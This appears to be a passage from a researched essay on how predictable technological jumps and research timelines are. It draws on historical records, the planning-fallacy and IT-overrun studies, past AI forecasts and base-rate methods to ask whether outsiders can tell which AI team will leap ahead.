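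None of these three figures is the chance that a given team will leap ahead. If there is a 1% chance of a jump in the next decade and ten teams are equally likely to make it, each has a 0.1% chance. Even the 0.1% isn't the chance of a local takeoff, because the investigation measured jumps in F(t), the frontier of the field, and rivals might match a team's jump within months. A team could also get decades ahead without any jump in the trend, if it kept improving at the usual rate while everyone else gave up.

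### Who was behind the ten jumps

| Event | Years ahead | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | The Egyptian state |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | About 400 | A private company, with Isambard Kingdom Brunel as engineer |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | A private company led by Cyrus Field |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Field again, with a new company |
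| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | The German military and the arms maker Krupp |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | John Alcock and Arthur Brown, one of several competing teams |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | A public authority serving New York and New Jersey |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | The US government |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | The Soviet state, in a race with the United States |
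| Superconductor above 90 kelvin, 1987 | 140 | Physicists in Houston and Huntsville, Alabama, among several rival groups |

Five of the jumps came from governments and public bodies, three from private companies, and the other two from the winners of open contests. Each has an identifiable team, which isn't surprising, since somebody has to set every record. What happened to those teams afterwards is more informative.

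Several of these breakthroughs brought very little practical benefit. The Great Eastern's owners apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years, then sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable, including Field's cable of 1866. The Paris Gun could throw a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shell was small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The Germans mainly wanted to frighten Parisians, and Grace suspects that someone could have built such a gun earlier if it had been worth the trouble.

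Both jumps owed more to what someone was willing to pay for than to any discovery. An outsider could not have predicted from a perfect graph of ship sizes that Brunel wanted an enormous ship. Similarly, Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable and put in a lot of his own money, and he kept founding companies after others had lost interest. Grace thinks he may have made fast transatlantic messages possible years earlier.

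The researchers also separated trends in product features, which are good to have but aren't a product's main purpose, from trends in product performance, or how well a product does its job. Of the 16 feature trends, such as the size of ships, 11 had at least one large jump, while none of the six performance trends did. This fits Christiano's view that effort makes progress steady, though six trends isn't many, and the researchers sorted the trends only loosely. But a huge, deliberate effort can also produce a jump, as it did with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, probably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

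A jump often attracts competitors. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The physicists in Houston and Huntsville, who had made a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, lost the record after about a year. By 1988 it was about 125 kelvin.

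### Thresholds that outsiders could have seen

Two of the ten jumps happened because a technology that had been improving steadily became good enough to qualify for the record. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop.

The record speed for crossing an ocean can jump even if the speed of liners and the speed and range of planes all improve smoothly. Until planes can fly far enough to cross, the record is the speed of the fastest liner. Once their range reaches the width of the ocean, the record becomes the speed of the fastest plane, so it jumps by the difference between the two speeds.

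The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes improved faster than ships, so by the time Alcock and Brown flew across, their plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

With missiles, the threshold itself sets the size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to start fast to go far. If you ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, an object launched at speed v and an angle of 45 degrees travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, which is

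√(gR / 2).

For 1,600 miles, this comes to about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 6,900 knots. The previous record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set by a plane in 1945. So even if rockets had improved gradually until then, the first missile to cross the ocean had to beat the record by a factor of more than 20.

Grace argues that someone watching the two trends could plausibly have predicted this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and simple physics gave the speed at which a rocket could reach another continent. Outside data would have worked here if anyone had used it at the time, but the forecaster would have had to choose the right pair of trends. Someone who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have seen nothing but planes until 1957.

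Extrapolating from earlier flights could have suggested that an Atlantic crossing would come soon, but not which crew would make it. Harry Hawker and Kenneth Mackenzie-Grieve tried in May 1919 and came down in the sea, and other crews were getting ready in Newfoundland when Alcock and Brown took off on their successful flight in June. Nuclear weapons also depended on a threshold, the critical mass for a chain reaction, but there was no earlier series of weak nuclear explosions to extrapolate from.

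### Chess and image recognition

Two of the 38 trends were in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. For chess, the researchers used the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program each year from 1984 to 2018. The trend was so smooth that a point in 2008 stands out for being four years ahead. Christiano wanted to make this comparison with Yudkowsky, and it favours Christiano, at least for most of the period. It doesn't answer his question about neural networks, because the leading conventional program, Stockfish, didn't add one until 2020, after the data end.

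The other trend was in image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Many people date the current AI boom from its victory, but AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend, which was based on only two earlier contests.

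The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and, for AlexNet without extra training data, 16.4% in 2012. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the first year's rate, the second drop would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years early.

The comparison with the other entrants is more relevant to a single team. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. At the old rate of progress, the runner-up was about four years behind AlexNet. This was a large lead for three people at one university, but a search for ten-year jumps would have missed it. The AlexNet team published its method, and by the 2013 contest most of the leading entrants used the same kind of network. That year's winner had an error rate of about 12%.

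### Suspected jumps and missing failures

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. They write on the methodology page that the sample is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. The ten events are also not an independent sample of technology, because four of them come from three overlapping measures of speed across the Atlantic.

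Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had earlier helped AI Impacts with data on ships, tried to avoid the first problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably hadn't been thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He judged that 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) had a big discontinuity, including aviation, printing, radar, transistors and nuclear weapons.

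That 24% isn't directly comparable with the 32% of AI Impacts' trends that had a large, robust jump, because Sempere counted whole technologies and AI Impacts counted particular measurements. He also relied on his own judgement where there were no good numbers, and he admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. AI Impacts left out the fall in book prices after the invention of printing because the earlier data were too unclear, which Sempere thought was too strict.

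Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, or 4 of the 50 (8%). A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts data provided a rough check. The group had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. Sempere had thought big jumps were plausible in seven of the eight. If three in seven is typical, about 5 of his 12 would pass, or 10% of the 50. The two estimates are close, but eight cases are too few to show much.

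For the technologies that had a big jump, the average wait before it was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. From this, Sempere estimated a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that ever has a big jump, and about 0.1% a year for one picked at random. For AI, he raised the chance of ever having one to 30%, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2% if AI is that kind of technology. He said he hadn't done this in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a big jump. A commenter disputed this, saying GPT-3 had continued a known pattern in which language models improve predictably as developers make them larger.

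An example from the same discussion shows how much the ten-year threshold misses. One commenter imagined a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that had been running for five years. It would cost about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the AI projects of the time. Given how fast developers were then increasing their computing power, spending 10,000 times as much would put the project slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted that as even a moderate jump, though the project's rivals would surely have noticed it.

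Another commenter thought the distinction between smooth and sudden progress was almost useless, because with enough hindsight anyone can find a measure that rises smoothly. He suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups, such as how progress in big ships looked to the Aztecs or to Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Sempere answered that he hadn't been explaining jumps away. He counted radar as a big discontinuity even though it improved over several versions during the Second World War, partly because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it. The commenter's question is closer to what people fear from a local takeoff, but it is harder to answer with a graph.

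A trend made of records also leaves out the teams that tried to leap ahead and failed. Engelbart's laboratory, for example, doesn't appear anywhere in the data. To estimate a team's chance of making a jump, you would divide the number of jumps by the number of serious attempts, which nobody has counted. If there were ten jumps in a hundred attempts, the chance would be 10%, but if there were ten in ten thousand, it would be 0.1%.

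The transatlantic telegraph is a small exception, because the failed attempts are well known. Field's companies tried once in 1857, twice in 1858, once in 1865 and once in 1866. Two of the five attempts succeeded, though one of those cables, laid in 1858, worked for only about a month. The 1866 cable lasted. Even this success rate comes from a selected case, because Field is famous for eventually succeeding.

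### How long first teams stayed ahead

Even a team that makes a jump may not keep its lead for long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tabulated several technology races in *Superintelligence* (2014) and concluded that the leader in a strategically important technology is usually ahead by between a few months and a few years. The dates for the two leading countries, taken from first tests, flights or deployments, give these gaps:

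| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
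| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on definitions. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviets didn't test a comparable bomb until 1955, which would make the gap three years. The first American in space didn't go into orbit, and the first American to orbit flew ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut.

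All six races were between two rich states that badly wanted to catch each other. A leader whose rivals don't know there is a race might stay ahead for longer. But leading AI companies watch each other closely and have plenty of money, so the comparison still has some value.

Bostrom used the table to judge whether an AI takeoff would last long enough for rivals to catch up. He thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasted months or a few years.

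The first country also needs time to use what it has. As late as 1948, the United States had fewer than a hundred nuclear bombs and relied on slow bombers to deliver them, and it did not use its monopoly to take control of the Soviet Union. A laboratory with the only strong AI could copy it much faster than the Americans could make plutonium, as long as it had enough computers to run the copies.

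Research on simultaneous invention also suggests that leads tend to be short. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued from surveys of hundreds of important technologies that several teams had invented nearly every one at about the same time. In Lemley's account, Edison found a better filament for a light bulb that others had developed.

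Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show what share of inventions have several inventors, because they collected only those that did. Lemley's broader claim is better evidence that other teams will also come up with the first team's big idea. It is weaker evidence about the size of the first team's lead, because "about the same time" can mean a few hours or several years, and a second inventor of the basic idea may still be far from a working product.

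A short lead can also matter a great deal or hardly at all. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, and his company dominated the American telephone business until the patent expired. Being early in electricity did much less for the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Edison became rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity.

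Calculus, one of the best-known cases of simultaneous discovery, shows that the public record may reveal little about a lead. Isaac Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s, about ten years before Gottfried Leibniz did. Newton showed his work to a few people and published almost none of it, so when Leibniz's first paper on the subject came out in 1684, most mathematicians did not know that anyone had been ahead of him.

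## How well research projects have been timed, by insiders and outsiders

To tell whether anyone saw a breakthrough coming, you need forecasts written down beforehand and the dates the work was finished, not just a list of breakthroughs. Researchers have collected such forecasts from students, weapons makers, and builders of railways and software. Only a few forecasts for AI teams are well known, most of them because they were so wrong.

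### Theses and tutorials

People often believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it on students in five studies.

In the first study, the researchers asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Four still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later. The other 33 had expected to need 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could.

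Although the students got the dates wrong, their predictions were a fairly good guide to the order in which they would finish. The predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so a student who named a later date than the others usually did finish later.

When students in another study talked aloud while making their predictions, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work and 1% were about problems with earlier projects. The researchers then tried to make people draw on past experience. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to finish a one-hour computer tutorial. Some predicted their finishing time without help, and some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished. A third group also described how the same thing might happen this time. Later, 123 other students predicted when the first group would finish.

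| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students without help | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Students who applied it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |
| Outside observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 days |

Remembering the past made little difference by itself. Applying it to the task removed the optimism but didn't change the size of the average error. The observers were too pessimistic by about as much as the students had been too optimistic.

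A forecast can lose its bias without becoming more accurate. Suppose two students both predict that they will finish in five days, and one takes five while the other takes nine. They are two days late on average, and their average error is also two days. If both had predicted seven days, their average lateness would have been zero, but each prediction would still have been off by two days. The outside view corrected the group's average without showing which student needed the correction.

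Project planners sometimes claim more than this experiment shows. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), for example, says that people's forecasts become significantly more accurate when they answer simple questions that require an outside view. In this experiment, the outside view reduced the bias in the forecasts but did not significantly reduce the size of the errors. However, a one-hour tutorial is very different from a research programme, and these students finished earlier than their memories of past work suggested, so those memories were a poor guide.

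### Missiles and software

In 1959 two economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, compared early and late cost estimates for 22 kinds of aircraft and missile (Marshall and Meckling, 1962, *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*). After adjusting for inflation and for changes in the number ordered, they found that the average cost per unit had risen to between 2.4 and 3.2 times the first estimate. The range comes from two analysts who made the adjustments separately.

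The errors were larger for more ambitious projects. Technical experts sorted the 22 systems by the size of the advance each had attempted. Costs rose to about 1.3 or 1.4 times the estimate for systems that attempted small advances, and to between 3.4 and 5 times for those that attempted large ones.

Marshall and Meckling had usable dates for ten of the systems. These entered service two years late on average, and the worst was five years late. They took 1.5 times as long as predicted, with a range from 1.1 to 2.5. A forecaster who knew this could have corrected a four-year estimate to six years, but the actual time might still have been anywhere from about four and a half to ten years. Marshall and Meckling concluded that, for estimates in general, a standard correction removes the bias but leaves a substantial error.

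They studied only the later part of development, when engineers turn tested ideas into useful equipment. They left out the search for new ideas, such as the first jet engine or the transistor, to keep the subject manageable, not because they thought that search was easier to predict. If strong AI still needs a discovery of that kind, their data probably make its development look more predictable than it is.

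Software is a closer comparison than missiles, and its average record is better. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects and found that the typical one stayed within budget and took 24% longer than planned. But Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected 5,392 IT projects and found that overruns follow a power law, so enormous ones are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. According to Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), in *Author's clarification*, 1,870 (40%) of the 4,677 projects with usable cost figures went over budget, and 495 (11%) cost more than twice as much as planned.

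They think the extreme cases happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part can cause a chain of faults in others, and they showed in a simulation that this process could produce the pattern. Schedules can go wrong as badly as budgets. They review an earlier study by Little, in which 106 software projects at one company took twice as long as estimated on average and nearly seven times as long in the worst case.

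### How reference class forecasting works

Bent Flyvbjerg, who worked on both IT studies, is also the best-known advocate of reference class forecasting. In this method, the forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its original estimate, and uses that spread of errors to correct the estimate for the new project.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a new railway line that its planners expect to cost £4 billion. Going by past rail projects, they would have to add 40%, or £1.6 billion, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and £2.7 billion to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%. Anyone who thinks the new line is safer or riskier than past projects can then adjust the figure, a step that *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) includes in the method.

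Kahneman and Tversky had a rule for how much weight a team's own estimate deserves. Let m be the average for the reference class, g the team's guess, and r the correlation between such guesses and what happens. If guesses and outcomes vary by about the same amount, the corrected forecast is

m + r(g − m).

If similar projects take eight years on average (m) and a team guesses two, the rule gives a forecast of eight years when such guesses have no predictive value (r = 0) and five years when r is 0.5. To use the rule, a forecaster needs enough finished projects to estimate both m and r, and no strong AI project has been finished.

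*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) nevertheless argues that new kinds of project benefit most from the outside view, because planners are likely to be most biased when they have no experience. That seems right for a city building its first subway, since its planners can use the records of other cities that already have one. But the outside view doesn't help when nobody has finished a project of that kind.

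The method also has trouble with a class in which most attempts fail. An overrun is the difference between a planned and an actual finish, so a team that gives up has no overrun and drops out of the data. Buehler and colleagues had to leave four unfinished theses out of their average for this reason. Let s be the share of attempts that ever succeed, and let F(t) be the share of those successes that come within t years. Then the chance that a new attempt has succeeded by year t is

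s × F(t).

About 60% of the teams that Kahneman's colleague remembered finished their curriculum, all within ten more years, so a similar team would have had about a 60% chance of finishing in that time. If only 30% of teams ever finished, there would be no date by which a team was more likely than not to have finished, so adding 40% to the team's schedule would make no sense.

The chance that a serious attempt succeeds, s, is also hard to estimate for strong AI. Suppose forty serious teams had tried and given up. If each had had a 7% chance of success, all forty would still have failed about one time in twenty, so the record would be compatible with any value of s from zero to about 7%. There is no agreed list of serious attempts, and the current ones haven't yet succeeded or failed.

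### AI teams on their own progress

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the next summer working on "artificial intelligence", the term that gave the field its name. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They forecast "a significant advance" in one or more of these problems if a well-chosen group worked on them together, though people often describe the proposal as a promise to solve AI in a summer.

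The 1956 Dartmouth workshop didn't really produce a significant advance. Participants came and went and mostly pursued their own ideas. The most impressive program discussed there, which proved theorems in logic, came from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, who had already done most of the work elsewhere.

Simon made bolder predictions in a November 1957 lecture, which he and Newell published the next year. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and compose music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

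Ten years later, the best chess programs were playing in amateur tournaments. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, so the forecast took four times as long to come true as Simon had allowed. That is a worse miss than any among the ten dated weapon systems in Marshall and Meckling's study. The fulfillment of the mathematics prediction can reasonably be dated to 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved a conjecture that had been open for about sixty years, although people had posed it. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to score.

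Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing their own chess program at the time, but it never came near the championship. Simon was right that a machine would succeed, but his date was 30 years too early, and the team that built the machine didn't exist when he made the prediction.

Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with a ten-year plan and the support of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Its planners wanted computers that could perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, hold conversations, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words at 90% accuracy. The project cost about $400 million. By 1992 its engineers had built parallel machines that roughly reached the lower speed target but couldn't converse or translate as planned. Moravec's forecast was similarly more accurate about hardware than about ability. Commercial computers had improved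 so much by then that few people wanted the project's special hardware, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people type in everyday knowledge, such as the fact that you can't be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and facts, nearly a hundred times his estimate, and had taken over 1,000 person-years, but it still lacked the broad common sense he was aiming for. His team had entered knowledge much faster than his estimate implied, but he had underestimated how much was needed, which he could have found out only by doing the work.

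OpenAI's forecast of its own progress has turned out much better so far. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, but said the company might totally fail. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the goal, by its own measurements. It described the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

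Marshall and Meckling's work suggests one reason for caution, which is that a team can trade cost, time and performance against each other and so can nearly always meet one target by relaxing another. Weapons makers usually insisted on performance and let the date slip. OpenAI met the date, spent what it liked, and judged the performance itself. An outside judge with a stricter idea of an intern might have concluded that OpenAI had missed the performance target.

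Altman's forecast was also easier than Simon's, because he looked eleven months ahead and had unreleased models to test, while Simon looked ten years ahead. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites a review of technology forecasts that found short-term forecasts generally did better than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones. OpenAI's 2028 target will be a harder test.

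### Ninety-five dated predictions

A few famous failures can't show how well AI predictions do in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges.

Even experts' predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. About a third of the 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

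Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, doesn't hold up. They agreed with a 2016 AI Impacts report that it came from a spreadsheet error. They also found that current predictions looked like the 15 that had already failed. This comparison is weak for a different reason. Only short-range or very old predictions could have failed by 2012, so the failed group couldn't include, for example, a prediction made in 1980 for 2030.

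Disagreement between experts is itself solid evidence of forecasting error, because if two experts' dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. Expert forecasts are still unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median date in large surveys of AI researchers moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. They add that the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

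Published predictions are also a biased sample because, as MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, pointed out in a 2013 essay, people who think AI is near are more likely to predict it in public. The essay contrasts these people with a more representative group of experts surveyed for a 1973 paper, whose most common answer was "more than 50 years".

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that a goal's predictability depends on whether it needs grind, meaning a large amount of ordinary work, or insight, meaning a new idea. Managers can estimate grind tolerably well, but the date of an insight is much harder to guess. According to MIRI's essay, the mathematician David Hilbert said in the early 1920s that everyone in his audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none would see a proof that a particular number built from the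 square root of 2 is transcendental. A mathematician proved the last one within a few years. Fermat's last theorem wasn't proved until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

Computer chess after Simon was mostly slow, steady work, and the outside view predicted its progress better than the insiders did. At the 1989 world championship for chess programs, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human champion. One named the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, between 1992 and 1995, while 28 guessed too late, including 11 who chose 2010 or later, and one said never. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the programs' steady improvement and was almost exactly right.

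Kurzweil's graph didn't indicate which team would win, but an outsider could have guessed correctly from the 1989 tournament by betting on the current leader. Deep Thought won that tournament, and some of its makers went on to build Deep Blue at IBM. This is some evidence that a lead can last when progress is steady, though many leaders in other fields have fallen behind, and one case can't establish how often leads last.

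### The Wright brothers and Langley

Insiders can also be far too pessimistic. In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in North Carolina that produced much less lift than they had calculated. Wilbur recalled in a 1908 speech in Paris that he had told his brother in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". They made their first powered flight in 1903. He said the experience had made him distrust himself and avoid predictions.

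Wilbur Wright told the story after he had become famous, when having been so wrong made him look good, so his exact words in 1901 are uncertain. His letters from December 1903 are better evidence. On the first attempt, on 14 December, the machine stalled and hit the sand. Wilbur wrote home that day, "There is now no question of final success." Three days later the brothers made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

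Between these two forecasts, the brothers tested around 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of controlled glides. In 1901 Wilbur didn't know which parts of the problem were still unsolved. By December 1903 he had a working engine and a machine that had briefly left the ground, and only the last step remained.

Outsiders disagreed as widely about flight as experts later did about AI. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in September 1901 that carrying even one man would require a new metal or a new force. H. G. Wells, in *Anticipations* (1901), thought a successful aeroplane very probable before 1950. In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that developing one might take one million to ten million years.

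The editorial was a response to a failure by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. Langley had written in 1897 that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. He was right about the field as a whole, and he had good reason to expect that his own team would open it. In 1896 one of his unmanned steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man, and the Smithsonian added about $20,000. The Wrights estimated that they spent less than $1,000 on their own work.

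Langley's pilot, Charles Manly, tried to take off from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903. He crashed into the river both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

That autumn, the Wrights' flying experience was a better guide to which team would succeed than Langley's advantages in money and equipment. The Wrights had taught themselves to balance and steer in the air, while Langley's pilot, Manly, had never flown anything. Langley had some seventy times as much money, an engine of about 52 horsepower against the Wrights' 12, and a record of powered flights with models. An outsider could have learned some of what the Wrights had done, because Wilbur had described the gliders to a meeting of engineers in Chicago in 1901 and the engineers had published his talk. But someone who didn't already know that control was the main difficulty would have had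 little reason to rank practice in gliders above money and horsepower.

The Wrights alone make a poor reference class, because people remember them for succeeding. Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine broke loose from its guide rails in 1894 and never flew freely. The French War Ministry paid for Clément Ader's aeroplane and gave up on it after a failed trial in 1897. Percy Pilcher had built a powered machine in England but died in a glider crash in 1899, before he could test it. If fifty teams say they are five years from success and one of them is right, the winner's biographer will find an accurate forecast, even though only 2% of the forecasts came true. Nobody has kept a full record of such forecasts for flight or for AI.

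### When scientists do their best work

Research on scientific careers avoids this problem by including obscure scientists. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues looked at 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years. They listed each physicist's papers in order of publication and found the one with the most citations in its first ten years. It was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Physicists tended to write their most cited paper early in their careers, but only because they published more papers then.

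If every order is equally likely, the chance that a scientist's next paper will beat all n earlier ones is

1 / (n + 1).

After a scientist has published 19 papers, the chance that the next one will be their best so far is 5%. A scientist halfway through a career of 40 papers has a 50% chance that their best is still to come, and the first 20 don't help predict which paper it will be.

A scientist's early papers give a clue to how good their later work will be. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is luck that varies from paper to paper and Q is a number that stays about the same for each scientist. A forecaster can estimate Q from someone's early papers and use it to predict who is likely to write a highly cited one, but the same data are almost no help in predicting when they will write it.

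However, a later study by Lu Liu and colleagues in *Nature* (2018) found that a scientist's most successful papers tend to come close together, in a streak that starts at an unpredictable time and lasts about four years. So a team that has just had one great success may be somewhat more likely to have another soon. Neither result applies directly to AI laboratories, where each model builds on the previous one, so later models are usually better.

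In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (2019), Yian Yin and colleagues compared people and groups who succeeded after several failures with those who eventually stopped trying. They used data on about 777,000 applications for US health research grants, venture capital investments in some 58,000 start-ups, and about 170,000 terrorist attacks. Success meant getting the grant, selling the company for a high price or taking it public, or killing at least one person.

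Both groups made many attempts, and their first attempts were about equally good. But those who would later succeed came back faster after each failure. The time before their next attempt followed roughly

Tₙ = T₁ / n^γ,

where T₁ is the wait after the first failure, Tₙ is the wait after the nth, and γ measures how quickly they speed up. If γ is 0.5 and the first wait is 12 months, the fourth is six months and the ninth is four. The waits of people who eventually gave up hardly shortened. Yin and colleagues explain the difference by how much people reuse from earlier attempts. Below a certain level of reuse they keep starting again, and above it they improve faster and faster.

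The two groups began to separate after only a failure or two, so an outsider using only dates could predict better than chance who would succeed. This is about the best evidence that outside data can identify a promising team early. But the method needs a record of failures. Grant agencies keep every rejected application, while an AI company can abandon a training run without telling anyone. Applications also succeed or fail within months, by the same standard each time, whereas no AI model has yet counted as a clear success at strong AI.

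### One yearly chance, several teams

Tom Davidson, who later helped estimate how much room AI has left to improve, tried to build a base rate for strong AI out of failure alone. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he treated each year since the field began in 1956 as one trial, which either produces strong AI or doesn't. Let f be the chance you would have given the first trial before seeing any results. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

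1 / (1/f + n).

With f at one in two, this becomes Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2), a 200-year-old formula for estimating the chance of something you know nothing about. Davidson rejected that value because it implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building strong AI in the first year they tried. He instead based f on other ambitious goals, including well-known mathematical conjectures, and settled on about one in 300. He called the method "semi-informative" because it uses a rough idea of how hard such goals are but nothing about how AI works.

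By the end of 2020 the field had failed for 65 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 365, or about 0.3%. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

For the 16 years to the end of 2036, the probability is 16/380, or about 4%. Davidson then tried counting trials by the amount of research done or computing power used. Both have been growing fast, so a year now contains many more trials than a year in the 1960s. Combining these versions, he arrived at about 8% by 2036.

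The method is more transparent than drawing an arrow on a graph, because it states f explicitly and anyone can dispute the value. But the answer depends heavily on f. Laplace's starting value gives 20% for the same 16 years instead of 4%. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point. He deliberately ignored how close current systems seem to be, so anyone with evidence about that should adjust it.

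It says very little about one team, because every trial belongs to the whole field. Suppose the field's chance of success in some year is 4%, much higher than in Davidson's calendar-year version. If five teams are equally good and work independently, each has a chance q, where

1 − (1 − q)⁵ = 4%,

so q is about 0.8%. Over ten years at the same rate, the field would have about a one-in-three chance of success, and any given team would have about a 7% chance of getting there first.

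The 0.8% figure assumes that all five teams are equally likely to succeed, and nothing in the field's record supports that assumption. One team could have a 3.2% chance and the other four 0.2% each, and the total would still be about 4%. The leading team would be 16 times as likely as any rival to succeed that year, but a run of failures across the whole field would be just as likely as if the teams were equal.

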